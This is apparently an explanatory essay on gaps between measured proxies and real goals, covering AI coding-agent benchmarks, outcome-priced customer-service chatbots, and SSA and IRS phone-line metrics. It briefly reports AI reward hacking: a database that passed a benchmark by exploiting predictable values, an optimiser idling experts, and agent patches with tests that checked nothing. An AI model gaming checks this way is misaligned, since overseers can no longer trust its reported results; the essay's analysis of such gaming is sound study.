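The database had a requirement gap because nobody had written down that it must store whatever its users supply, and a model gap because the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real data. Closing one gap would not close the other. Adding the missing requirement changes little if the tests still use predictable values. Unpredictable values would have prevented this trick, but a database that lost everything in a power cut could still pass if nobody had required the data to survive one.

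Either gap can also occur alone. In another of the paper's cases, an optimiser had to balance the load across the "experts" in an AI model, which are sub-networks that each handle part of the work. It improved its score by sending some experts no work. The test conditions were realistic enough, but the objective left out the requirement that every expert get some work.

A mathematical proof that *P* satisfies *R* under *M* would not have helped with the database, because the proof would rely on the same incomplete *R* and *M*. For the same reason, Krentsel and colleagues doubt that adding more AI reviewers is enough if they all work from the same documents. They recommend releasing a new version to a few users first, monitoring it, and revising the requirements and tests when something goes wrong. They accept that both gaps can be closed for a narrow enough job. For example, a circuit that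 adds two 8-bit numbers has a finite list of inputs and one right answer for each, as long as its speed and power consumption don't matter.

The database was plainly a case of gaming, which AI researchers call "reward hacking", and it was easy to recognise once somebody looked because everyone knew what a database was for. The written requirements didn't state that a database must store data, an omission the paper acknowledges with "certainly we didn't!" Maintainability is also a requirement gap, but it is harder to notice because software that is difficult to repair works normally until someone has to repair it.

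### What happens to agents' code after the merge

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for signs that coding agents were filling projects with bad code. It examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed the merged ones for 90 days. Projects later reverted, or undid, 11.5% of the human pull requests, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Cognition's Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not clearly differ from the human rate. None of the five agents' code needed more follow-up work per changed line than human code. Kraishan concludes that the extra maintenance work people feared had not appeared within that period.

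This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of METR's results, but it has limits. People may give agents easier and better-defined tasks. Many of the Codex pull requests also came from projects outside the human sample, and maintainers who hardly review an agent's work may be slow to notice changes they should undo. Ninety days is also a short time to look for problems that may not appear until somebody needs to extend the code.

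Other researchers have measured how long agents' code survives before anyone changes it, and they disagree. One team found that human-written lines lasted longer than those of every agent it studied. Another found that human and agent code lasted about equally long but that agents' code needed more bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues tested how much such results depend on method. They ran 88 versions of the analysis on 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests, varying how they tracked a line, what counted as a change and which projects they compared.

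Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The result for Devin, which works more independently, depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, people changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions of the analysis, but in only three once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. Comparisons within the same project showed no difference. The result about extra bug fixes also depended on how fixes were identified.

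How long code survives is an ambiguous sign of its quality. A line may last for years because it is well written, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

### A merge is weak evidence too

METR treated maintainers' decisions as the real standard and the tests as the proxy. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that maintainers' acceptance of code in everyday projects is also a proxy. They studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents claimed to make software faster or use less memory, and they re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three helped less than claimed, six made no meaningful difference and three made the software slower.

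Fourteen of the 30 patches also changed what the software did in a way the description did not mention. One new search method could miss an entry, depending on the order in which entries had been added. A limit on how often each client could use a service stopped working properly once more than 1,024 clients were active. None of the patches' tests covered these situations.

The tests often could not check the improvement either. In 17 of the 28 cases where they could run on the old code, they passed on that code too, so they could not show that the patch had done anything. In another pull request, an added test required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, when the old version already took only about 0.04 milliseconds.

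A project's history with agents best predicted whether a fix was merged. Maintainers accepted 33% of these fixes in projects that had previously merged few agent pull requests, and 84% in projects that had merged over 90% of their agent pull requests. Having any kind of test made no detectable difference. Familiarity had also helped human contributors. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 study of about 660,000 pull requests in which earlier contact with a project's maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

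The researchers picked the 30 fixes from those that included a test change and that they could run, so the sample is not random. Speed is also harder to judge by reading than most qualities of code. The maintainers in METR's study worked under better conditions than most maintainers do. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly, and they didn't know who had written each patch. Their judgement is better evidence than an ordinary merge, particularly on readability. But they could not run the tests, so they could also have missed a subtle bug.

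### Newer models, and a grader for maintainability

METR has not published a similar study of late-2026 models. Goel and colleagues at Microsoft provide a partial substitute, a study of 18 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. They took patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, removed one block of changes at a time and ran the tests again. If the patch still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

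The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had, but most of the additions were tests and documentation, two of the things METR had found missing in 2025. On average, 89% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86% in a developer's. When the researchers planted small bugs, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, while the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

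The comparison of code blocks is not fully reliable because it uses the same tests to decide which blocks are needed. By that standard, a third of the blocks in the developers' own patches were unneeded. When the researchers also compared how the software behaved with and without each block, that share fell to 3%, and the agents' small advantage became a disadvantage of 4.5 points. However, this second method favours developers because it uses their patches as the reference. On a separate benchmark of longer tasks, the models that passed the most tests tended to leave more unneeded code, but there was no such relationship on SWE-bench Verified.

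Cognition, the maker of Devin, has tried to score maintainability directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that the company released in June 2026. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and a rubric for each. Tests check whether the code works, a program checks whether the patch changes unrelated files, and an AI grader judges style and design. Maintainers would refuse a patch that fails any of the criteria called "blockers", and such a patch scores zero.

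One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print all of the program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly printed the first line through the function and the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output can't detect the mistake. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer had made this mistake grounds for rejecting a change.

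In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition has since revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the new version tests whether a patch is good enough to merge, "not just whether it passes tests". Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 on its 100 hardest tasks in October 2026, according to LLM Reference, but some of the difference may come from the revision rather than from progress. The scores also combine several criteria, so they are not the percentage of patches that a maintainer would merge.

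FrontierCode shows that a program can grade at least part of what makes code maintainable, but only after a great deal of human work. The maintainers spent over 6,000 hours preparing the benchmark, more than 40 hours a task, whereas SWE-bench took its tests from existing pull requests. One of the new checks runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code and requires them to fail, which would have exposed many of the empty tests that Qi and colleagues found. Each task's author also has to try to get a passing score with a bad solution, as a lazy or hostile programmer might. Cognition then has Devin look for ways to cheat that the author missed.

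## Customer-service chatbots paid per resolved conversation

Many companies that sell customer-service chatbots now charge for each conversation their software resolves. Unlike the tests in a coding benchmark, which either pass or fail, a customer-service conversation often just stops, and the seller has to decide whether the customer got what they needed or gave up.

Intercom, a San Francisco software company, introduced this kind of pricing in 2023 with its chatbot Fin, charging $0.99 per resolution. The buyer is the business that puts Fin on its website or app, and the customer is the person who asks Fin for help.

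### From seats to outcomes

Companies usually sell business software for a regular fee per employee who uses it. This model did not suit Intercom's chatbot, Fin, well, according to a case study by Stripe, the payments company that handles Intercom's billing. If Fin worked well, a buyer with 1,000 service staff might eventually need only 200, so Intercom would earn less as its product improved. Intercom could have charged for every conversation, but buyers in early 2023 were reluctant to pay for something that might not work. Charging only for resolved conversations moved that risk to Intercom. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* that the company expected each resolution to cost it $1.21 at first.

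In a 2026 survey, 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. OpenAI now lets some large buyers pay only when its AI completes a task such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

### What counts as resolved

Intercom charges for two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a guide for buyers who run Fin on another company's help-desk software, sets the wait for an assumed resolution at 24 hours without a customer reply.

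Fin must have given an actual answer, so a greeting doesn't count, and neither does a clarifying question that the customer ignores. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. According to its help page, the buyer still pays if a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. Phone calls cost $1.99 and have a looser rule. A call counts as resolved once the caller has had one answer, even if the line drops.

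Intercom's competitor Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the chatbot satisfactorily resolved the request. If the model judges that it did, Zendesk records a "verified resolution" and charges for it. Otherwise, Zendesk records a "contained resolution", which is free. The standard price is $1.50 per resolution bought in advance and $2 otherwise, according to Tutova (2026), in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*.

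The model that scores the conversation can detect an answer about the wrong product, which a timer can't. But it has only the text, so it can't verify that a promised refund arrived. Zendesk advertises that buyers are "never charged for abandoned chats", which is true only if the model can detect them.

### One thousand conversations

Containment, deflection and resolution are easy to confuse. Containment is the share of conversations with a chatbot that end without reaching a person. Deflection is the share of requests that staff never have to handle, through the chatbot or any other channel. Resolution is the share in which the chatbot solves the customer's problem.

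Companies do not use terms such as "call deflection" consistently. Cisco (2025), which sells call-centre software, defines it as routing calls to other channels, so a phone call moved to a chatbot would count as deflected even if the chatbot failed.

The following figures are invented to show how the measures can differ. Of 1,000 customers who start a conversation with a chatbot:

- 300 ask for a person and reach one.
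- 50 leave before the chatbot has answered.
- 150 get an answer and confirm that it solved their problem.
- 350 get an answer that solves their problem and leave without saying so.
- 150 get an answer that doesn't help, and give up.

Of the 200 who left without help, 80 later phone the company.

| Measure | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | 700 | 70% |
| Resolution as Intercom counts it (150 confirmed, 500 assumed) | 650 | 65% |
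| Deflection | 620 | 62% |
| Problems the chatbot solved | 500 | 50% |

At $0.99 per conversation counted as resolved, the buyer pays $643.50, or about $1.29 for each problem solved. The phone calls don't reduce the bill because, under its written rule, Intercom cancels a charge only when the customer returns to the same conversation.

Charging only for confirmed resolutions would also be inaccurate. The buyer would pay $148.50, and Intercom would get nothing for the 350 customers it helped who did not say so. Many people close a chat once they have their answer, so it is reasonable to count some silence as success, but it is hard to know how much.

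Now suppose the buyer makes the option to reach a person harder to find. Of the 300 customers who would have asked for a person, 100 get an unhelpful answer and give up. Containment rises to 80% and Intercom's resolution rate to 75%. The chatbot still solves only 500 problems, and the staff lose the chance to help those 100 customers.

### What buyers complained about

Intercom forum user bosbeest works for a company that makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums. When a machine breaks down, its operators have a queue of visitors waiting. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (2025), bosbeest describes seeing Fin give these customers wrong instructions. Staff stepped in before the customer had asked for a person, and Intercom counted the conversation as resolved by Fin. To avoid the charge, staff would have had to let a stressed customer try the wrong steps first. When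 a server was overloaded, staff replied to everyone affected straight away, and each reply cost about a dollar.

According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule to stop buyers from cheating. Without it, a buyer could have staff add a message after every correct answer and never pay. But the rule also credits Fin with problems that people solved. Another user suggested that Intercom could ignore staff interventions and investigate only buyers who made unusually many.

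In a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (2025), bosbeest checked four weeks of conversations. Fin had taken part in 40, of which Intercom had marked 16 (40%) as resolved, but bosbeest judged that Fin had solved only seven (17.5%). This assessment comes from one dissatisfied buyer with unusual equipment and covers a small number of cases. Others on the forum were happier with Fin, and one said confirmed resolutions had risen from about 15% to almost 30% after Fin began learning from past conversations.

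At an event on 21 May 2025, Intercom announced that it would no longer charge when staff replied after Fin. Within two weeks, it told the forum that the announcement had been a mistake and the rule had not changed. According to Intercom's help page, the buyer still pays if staff join after Fin has answered and before the customer asks for more help. Intercom also charges in some cases where the customer asked for a person. If the buyer has set Fin to collect information before handing over and the customer stops replying at that point, the conversation counts as resolved.

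Zendesk's buyers raised similar objections in 2024 under the company's announcement, *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* One reported that in about 60% of the resolutions Zendesk counted, the customer had simply left. Another expected to pay for 2,100 resolutions, 401 of which customers had confirmed. Zendesk replied that it had corrected cases where the chatbot had only asked the customer to clarify the request. Neither buyer's figures show how many of the silent customers had been helped.

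### Changes to the count

Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) announced in March that the company would charge for Fin's "outcomes" rather than only its resolutions. Outcomes also include handoffs that the buyer has planned. For example, Fin might collect the details of a disputed payment and then pass the case to an employee for approval. Intercom earned nothing for such handoffs under the old rule, although a person may well be the right one to decide. The new rule removes that penalty, but the buyer can now pay for an outcome before anyone has solved the customer's problem. Intercom kept handoffs out of its resolution rate.

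Until 18 May 2026, Zendesk's "automated resolution rate" included only verified resolutions. The rate has kept its name but now includes contained resolutions too, as Zendesk (2026) explains in a notice to buyers. If Zendesk's model had verified 550 of the 650 answered conversations in the invented example, the rate would have been 55% under the old formula and 65% under the new one, with no change in the service.

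Zendesk warned buyers that their resolution rate might rise, and it still charges only for verified resolutions. But it also recalculated up to two years of past results, so the trend on a buyer's dashboard shouldn't jump in May. A manager who missed the notice could easily mistake the new rate for the old one, without realizing that Zendesk had redefined it.

Both companies also changed their billing in ways that helped buyers. Until May 2026, Zendesk charged for some automatic email replies if nobody wrote back within 72 hours, with no check by a language model. That month it also gave buyers a table of the tickets behind their usage. Late in bosbeest's first thread on Intercom's forum, a contributor who had built a tool for recounting resolutions complained that no invoice listed the conversations. Intercom's help page now explains how to find each one.

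### How many silent customers got help

Intercom puts Fin's average resolution rate at 67% across more than 7,000 teams. *Intercom's decisive bet on AI* (Poyar, 2025) reports that the rate started at about 25% and had reached 56% by May 2025. Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, told Tutova that AI resolves 80% to 90% of support requests at the company's most advanced buyers. Both companies earn more when these figures rise. Fin has probably improved a great deal, as the models behind such products have, but its resolution rate includes assumed resolutions, so it can't show how much of the rise came from better answers.

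Zendesk also reports that total interactions roughly doubled among teams that had automated a median of 41% of them. In Caruana (2026), *Zendesk moves beyond ticket closures with outcome-based AI*, a Zendesk executive attributes the increase to people asking for help they would previously have gone without. Customers who come back because the first answer failed would also raise the total.

There is little independent evidence. In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) study customers who leave a text conversation without any sign that they have gone. In an earlier version of the study, they explain that these departures make common measures of customers' experience uncertain. They studied people waiting for human agents, so their research shows that the problem is older than AI chatbots, but not how many of Fin's assumed resolutions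 were real.

The closest test is Potteiger (2026), *What sentiment analysis can't see*, a study of 70,450 support conversations that an online fundraising company held through Intercom and Fin. Potteiger used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to estimate the customer's satisfaction in each conversation from 1 to 5, then compared the estimates with the 3,911 ratings customers had left.

Only 355 of those ratings were low (3 or less), and the model identified 31% of them. When it predicted a low rating, it was right about half the time. It missed some unhappy customers who stayed polite throughout. One had been charged twice for a donation and could not get a refund. The model estimated the customer's satisfaction at 4, but the customer gave a 1 and called the experience "a definite run around".

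This gives reason to doubt that a language model can reliably identify customers who gave up, but it doesn't give an error rate for Zendesk's check. Satisfaction differs from resolution, and Zendesk may use a better model or better instructions. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of analysis. Only about one conversation in eighteen had a rating, and the study left out conversations with fewer than three messages. That excludes the clearest kind of assumed resolution, in which a customer asks one question, gets one answer and leaves.

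Complaints to a regulator, or a company's decision to bring back human staff, could show that a chatbot was failing people, but not what share of assumed resolutions were false. To estimate that share, someone other than the seller could contact a random sample of customers who had stopped replying, a few days later, and ask whether their problem was solved.

### The case for paying by outcome

Counting silence as a resolution seems less strange when compared with the measures it replaced. Caruana notes that companies typically judge support teams by the number of calls they take and close, and a person can close a call without solving anything. A per-seat fee doesn't depend on results. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI agents, points out that other ways of charging also create bad incentives. Charging by the amount of text rewards long answers, and a flat subscription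 rewards sellers for cutting quality to save money.

Outcome pricing gives the seller a reason to improve the product. Poyar writes that every gain in Fin's resolution rate raises Intercom's revenue, which motivates its engineers to find more. But Intercom earns the same $0.99 when a customer gives up quietly, so the quality of the incentive depends on how accurately resolutions are counted. *Teaming Up with AI* warns that checking results is noisy and costly, and that the checker is often another AI. One contract it describes saves money by using a cheap signal, the length of an answer, to decide whether to inspect the result more closely.

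A plan that Zendesk introduced in late 2026 has no seat fees and charges from $0.99 for an issue resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both". This gives Zendesk less reason to keep customers away from staff, but the company buying the plan still has a reason to do so, because it pays the staff's wages.

Buyers can read all these definitions before they sign, but summaries sometimes leave out an important part. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that Intercom charges "only when a customer confirms" the answer worked. Intercom also charges for some conversations without that confirmation, so a buyer who relied on the summary would get a larger bill than expected.

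The customer may never see a definition of "resolved" and probably doesn't know that closing the window can count as a success. The buyer's interests don't always match the customer's either. If a customer gives up on a $40 refund, the buyer pays 99 cents and keeps the $40. But the buyer may lose that customer to a competitor, so it has a reason to find out whether people who stop replying got help or gave up. A public agency has less reason to find out, since people who give up on its phone line usually can't go elsewhere.

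## Government phone lines answered by bots

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits to about 74 million people in the United States, and many of them call because a payment has stopped or a claim is stuck. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, gets calls from people who can't pay their tax debt or whose refund it is withholding. Both agencies have cut staff and are sending more callers to automated systems. Frank Bisignano runs both agencies, as SSA commissioner and IRS chief executive, and under him both changed the phone figures they publish.

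### How Social Security averages its waits

The SSA's main figure for its national phone line is the "average speed of answer". *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, defines this as the average time callers actively wait on hold before they speak to an employee. The clock starts when a caller asks for an employee and stops when somebody answers or the caller accepts a callback. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers a callback at the start. A caller who accepts this first offer can hang up and keep a place in the queue, and the SSA counts that caller's wait as zero because the caller is no longer on hold.

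In the fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had stayed on hold and served another 23.8 million by callback. The people on hold waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. The average therefore works out roughly as follows:

(9.3 million × 59 minutes + 23.8 million × 0 minutes) ÷ 33.1 million ≈ 17 minutes

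The audit gives the year's actual figure as 15 minutes. Callbacks took 109 minutes on average, and including that time would have raised the figure to about 95 minutes.

One reason to treat callbacks differently is that someone waiting for the phone to ring can cook dinner or look after a child, so an hour of that is easier than an hour on hold. But an average that counts callbacks as zero-minute waits describes neither group, and it can fall even when nobody gets through sooner. If a third of the people on hold in 2025 had taken a callback instead, the average would have dropped to about 11 minutes.

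### Why the audit found the figures accurate

Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the audit in July 2025, the month the SSA removed hold and callback times from its website. Her staff had made test calls and waited an hour and 45 minutes on average. The SSA's published average for June was 13 minutes.

The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data and got the same results. They concluded that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. The recalculation tested whether the SSA had applied its own formula correctly, and the agency had. Warren had also asked whether the public was getting complete information, but the audit's main finding covers only accuracy.

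The SSA then described the result in different words. In its news release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, the agency announced that it had reduced "the average wait time" from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September. The auditors had verified those numbers as the average speed of answer. They also published the waits themselves, in minutes:

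| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Average wait for callers who stayed on hold | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

The critics are right that a caller in September 2025 who had read about a seven-minute wait would probably have waited much longer, although the SSA did calculate the figure correctly, as the auditors found. Warren told Nextgov that Bisignano had "lied", but the audit did not examine his intentions.

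The improvement was real too, since all three measures fell by more than half between January and September. The comparison with the previous year is less certain because the 2024 figures came from an older phone system and the auditors did not check them.

Bisignano told lawmakers that statistics on waiting times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. This is a fair concern if a person who needs help sees "two hours" and gives up. SSA staff explained more generally to the auditors that the website showed whatever the agency's leaders considered most important for the public. The SSA had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year. The site added 13 phone measures in March 2025, and most were gone by July.

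### Callers who never enter the average

About 25 million of the 94 million calls to the national line in 2025 ended without service. Some callers hung up after an average of 22 to 38 minutes on hold, depending on the month. Others missed all three of the system's attempts to call them back. The SSA also cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day, and those callers have to start again. In March, 29% of callers seeking an employee reached full queues and heard a message asking them to try later.

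The published averages leave out the waits of callers who give up. A person who hangs up after 40 minutes on hold has no effect on the average, while a person who holds for 50 minutes and gets through raises it. The totals count calls instead of people, so they can't show how many callers tried again and eventually got help.

### When a bot counts as service

The Social Security Administration introduced a conversational phone bot in April 2025 that can answer 74 common questions. Older automated menus let callers check a claim or request a benefit letter at any hour. According to the agency's Office of the Inspector General, automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025.

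This growth explains the SSA's claim that it served 65% more callers in 2025. It served 68 million that year, which implies about 41 million in 2024. If automation handled 3.6 million of the 2024 calls, employees handled about 37 million, and that number fell to 33 million in 2025. Automation would then account for the whole increase.

The automated total may be too high. Until April 2025, the SSA counted each automated response as a separate call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about the nearest office counted twice. The auditors accepted the monthly figures only from May onwards. Automation handled 1.6 million calls in September, according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. That is well below the year's monthly average, but call volume had also fallen since the spring, so the counting error may explain only part of the difference.

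Handling a call also doesn't always mean helping the caller. The SSA counts callers as having abandoned its automated system only if they hang up without giving a response or completing a task. Someone who asked a question, got an irrelevant answer and hung up would apparently count as served, much as companies count a customer who gives up on a chatbot as "contained".

AARP, which represents older Americans, called the line about 25 times in 2025. The bot sometimes confused Social Security with Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit with different rules. A Philadelphia legal-aid lawyer told AARP that one client asked about an overpayment and was told about a railroad retirement programme, and that the bot cut off other clients when it registered their questions as answered. She also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch. These samples are small and selective,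 since AARP was looking for problems and legal-aid clients tend to have complicated cases.

The SSA offers its own survey only to callers who spoke to an employee. In 2025, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Callers who dealt only with the bot aren't included in that figure, and to give feedback they have to find a form on the website.

Automation has since come to handle 40% of calls, and the average speed of answer fell to 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The agency also reported that no callers had received a busy message in the last six months of that year, a clear gain for people who would once have been turned away, whatever happened after they got through.

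### The IRS and its "level of service"

For more than 20 years, the IRS judged its phones by a fraction:

level of service = calls answered by employees ÷ calls routed to employees

In the 2024 tax filing season, which runs from January to mid-April, employees answered about 9 million of 10.3 million such calls, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *Taxpayer Advocate points out problems with IRS taxpayer telephone service*. The IRS reported a level of service of 88%, but employees answered 31% of the 39.9 million calls that taxpayers made in all.

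The denominator for the level of service left out callers whom the IRS had sent to a recording or a bot, many who hung up early, and everyone who called a line outside the Accounts Management division. One line within that division, for questions about individual accounts, received about a million calls. Employees answered 31% of them, yet the line's level of service was 85%.

Sending callers to a bot can raise a phone line's level-of-service score. Suppose 500 callers want an employee and the staff can answer 400, for a level of service of 80%. If the IRS sends 50 of those callers to a bot and the staff still answer 400 of the remaining 450, the score rises to 89%. Service has improved if the bot helped all 50, but the score would rise just as much if it helped none of them.

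*Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), compared the IRS's headline figures with its wider data. Across all staffed lines, the 2024 level of service was 63%, and the average wait was eight minutes instead of the advertised three. By June, after the filing season, the level of service on the main lines had fallen to 48%. The IRS also restarted its count of the wait time whenever it transferred a caller to another queue, and a third of calls were transferred at least once.

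TIGTA asked the IRS to publish the wider figures. The agency refused, saying that level of service doesn't show what callers experience and that wait times for over a hundred lines would confuse people. TIGTA replied that a caller who expects a three-minute wait may get frustrated and hang up. Bisignano had argued at the SSA that publishing long waits would drive callers away.

The measure reflected a real recovery. In 2022, when the IRS was still struggling with the pandemic's effects, its level of service was 15%. The agency then hired about 5,000 phone staff, and employees answered 3.2 million more calls in fiscal 2024 than in 2023.

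Pursuing the target left other work undone, however. The Treasury Secretary had set a goal of 85% for the level of service, which did not count taxpayers waiting for replies to letters. The IRS therefore kept enough people by the phones to cover the busiest moments, although the same employees also deal with letters and account problems. In the 2023 filing season they spent nearly 1.3 million hours waiting for calls, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), a watchdog inside the IRS. It estimates that they could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in that time.

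### What replaced it

In January 2026, Bisignano announced that the IRS would stop using level of service. He said its replacement would "more accurately capture how the IRS serves taxpayers today", according to News From The States. The new measures are average speed of answer, the share of callers who hang up, and "time on line". Counting people who hang up should include some of the missing callers. But Johnson and Holtzblatt, in *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?*, ask how the IRS will treat someone who goes through a bot before reaching an employee, or who tries to reach one afterwards.

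The IRS had calculated that it needed 3,500 new phone staff to reach 85% in 2026. It hired about two-thirds of them, lowered its target to 70%, and shortly afterwards dropped the measure. Watchdogs had been asking for a better measure for years, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the IRS wanted to avoid publishing a poor score.

The division that runs the main lines adopted an "assistor service rate" on 26 January. The IRS describes this as "LOS + Live Chats" (LOS is level of service) in its replies published in Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, so the new rate seems to keep the old fraction and add typed conversations with employees.

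The IRS also planned a broader "customer response rate", to begin by 1 October 2026:

customer response rate = (calls and chats answered + paper cases closed) ÷ (calls and chats received + paper cases received)

If employees answered 60 of 100 calls and closed 90 of 100 paper cases, the rate would be 75%. Combining the two would weaken the incentive to leave staff idle by the phones, because closing a paper case would count as much as answering a call. The formula counts a call once an employee answers it, whether or not the employee solves the problem, although the IRS says the rate will show the percentage of inquiries "resolved".

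The difference matters even when a person answers. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recorded calls, all of which would count as answered, and judged that 26% fell short of the required quality. Employees gave wrong information in 14 calls. In 22 calls, the line dropped, the employee disconnected the call or a promised transfer never happened.

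The customer response rate does not appear to have started on time. An August 2026 update in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Improve Automation and Metrics to Enhance the Taxpayer Experience* describes it as still in development and awaiting approval from IRS leaders. The IRS "may" begin collecting baseline figures during fiscal 2027, which started on 1 October. By early December there was no public sign that the measure had taken effect. Congress may require more disclosure in the meantime through a bipartisan Senate bill, which Heckman (2026) describes in *IRS could be required to publicly report wait times and backlogs*.

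### Bots, staff cuts and older flaws

The "level of service" measure was flawed before the recent cuts and the current bots. In 2018, the Taxpayer Advocate Service complained that the measure reflected where the IRS had sent callers instead of the help they needed. Employees answered 32% of calls to the main lines that year. In 2019, TIGTA recommended publishing a "level of access" and either covering every line or stating clearly which ones the figure left out. The SSA's phone service also had problems before its bot. A 2020 SSA OIG audit found that phone staffing had fallen by 12% and that service compared poorly with other call centres.

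Staff cuts partly explain what happened in 2026. The IRS began that filing season with about 74,000 employees, down 27% from a year earlier. It also moved employees from the phones to paperwork, as the Taxpayer Advocate had recommended, which sped up replies to letters but contributed to longer waits on some phone lines.

Individual lines show how uneven the effect was. On the main identity-theft line, employees answered 598,000 calls in the 2024 season and 573,000 in 2026, while the average wait rose from four minutes to nine. Another line serves people who must prove their identity before the IRS will release a refund. Employees there answered 486,000 calls in 2024 and 459,000 in 2026, with a 20-minute wait in both years. In 2026 only 19% of calls to that line reached an employee, but the share had been just 16% before the cuts. (The 2026 percentages leave out voicebot calls, for which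 the IRS lacked complete data, so the two years aren't fully comparable.)

At the SSA, staffing explains the sharpest improvement in answer speed better than the bot does. The phone line lost 13% of its employees between October 2024 and June 2025. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office workers to the phones each day, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month. The bot had been running since April. It may have contributed to the spring improvement, but a surge of calls about a new benefits law was also ending then. The auditors did not examine whether moving those workers worsened service in the field offices.

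Automation's clearest effect on measurement is that far more calls now end with a bot, and neither agency's main phone figures show whether the bot solved the caller's problem.

### Asking whether the bot solved the problem

Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, asked the IRS to adopt, by the end of fiscal 2026, a measure of how well its chatbots and voicebots serve taxpayers and whether the IRS resolved their issues. The IRS replied that it already surveys bot users about whether they were satisfied, whether the bot was easy to use and whether it helped with their issue. The Taxpayer Advocate Service answered that satisfaction surveys can't show why an interaction failed, but it closed the recommendation as partially adopted.

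The IRS has a point, since the third survey question asks about more than satisfaction. But callers who hang up on a voicebot in frustration are unlikely to take the survey, so the results may leave out the failures that matter most.

Another method is to check whether callers come back. The IRS has described to the Taxpayer Advocate Service a "first touch resolution" rate, which counts a phone call or office visit as a success if the taxpayer doesn't call or visit again within 90 days. Applied to bots, this would count a call as a failure if the caller got a useless answer and tried again the next day. Like Intercom's assumed resolutions, it would still count someone who gave up altogether as a success, though 90 days is a much stricter test than Intercom's 24 hours.

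Having people judge a sample of bot calls would come closer to what Collins asked for. TIGTA's auditors already do this for calls that employees answer. The SSA told its inspector general that it routinely reviews transcripts of callers' exchanges with both employees and the automated system, so it could use them for a similar check on its bot.

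## Mathematics and science with automatic checkers

A program can check whether a mathematical proof is correct because that depends only on the proof, while whether a caller got the help they needed depends on facts that a phone system doesn't record. Proof-checking programs have existed for decades, but in 2026 AI systems used them to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians then had to say what they wanted from a proof besides correctness.

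### What a proof checker guarantees

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a user writes a theorem and then a proof broken into very small steps. A core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from a few axioms or from results the kernel has already accepted. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the steps.

A checked proof gives a stronger guarantee than a software test. For example, a test of the claim that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n* could try the first million numbers without ruling out a later exception. A proof covers every whole number. Since *n*² + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, the product is always even.

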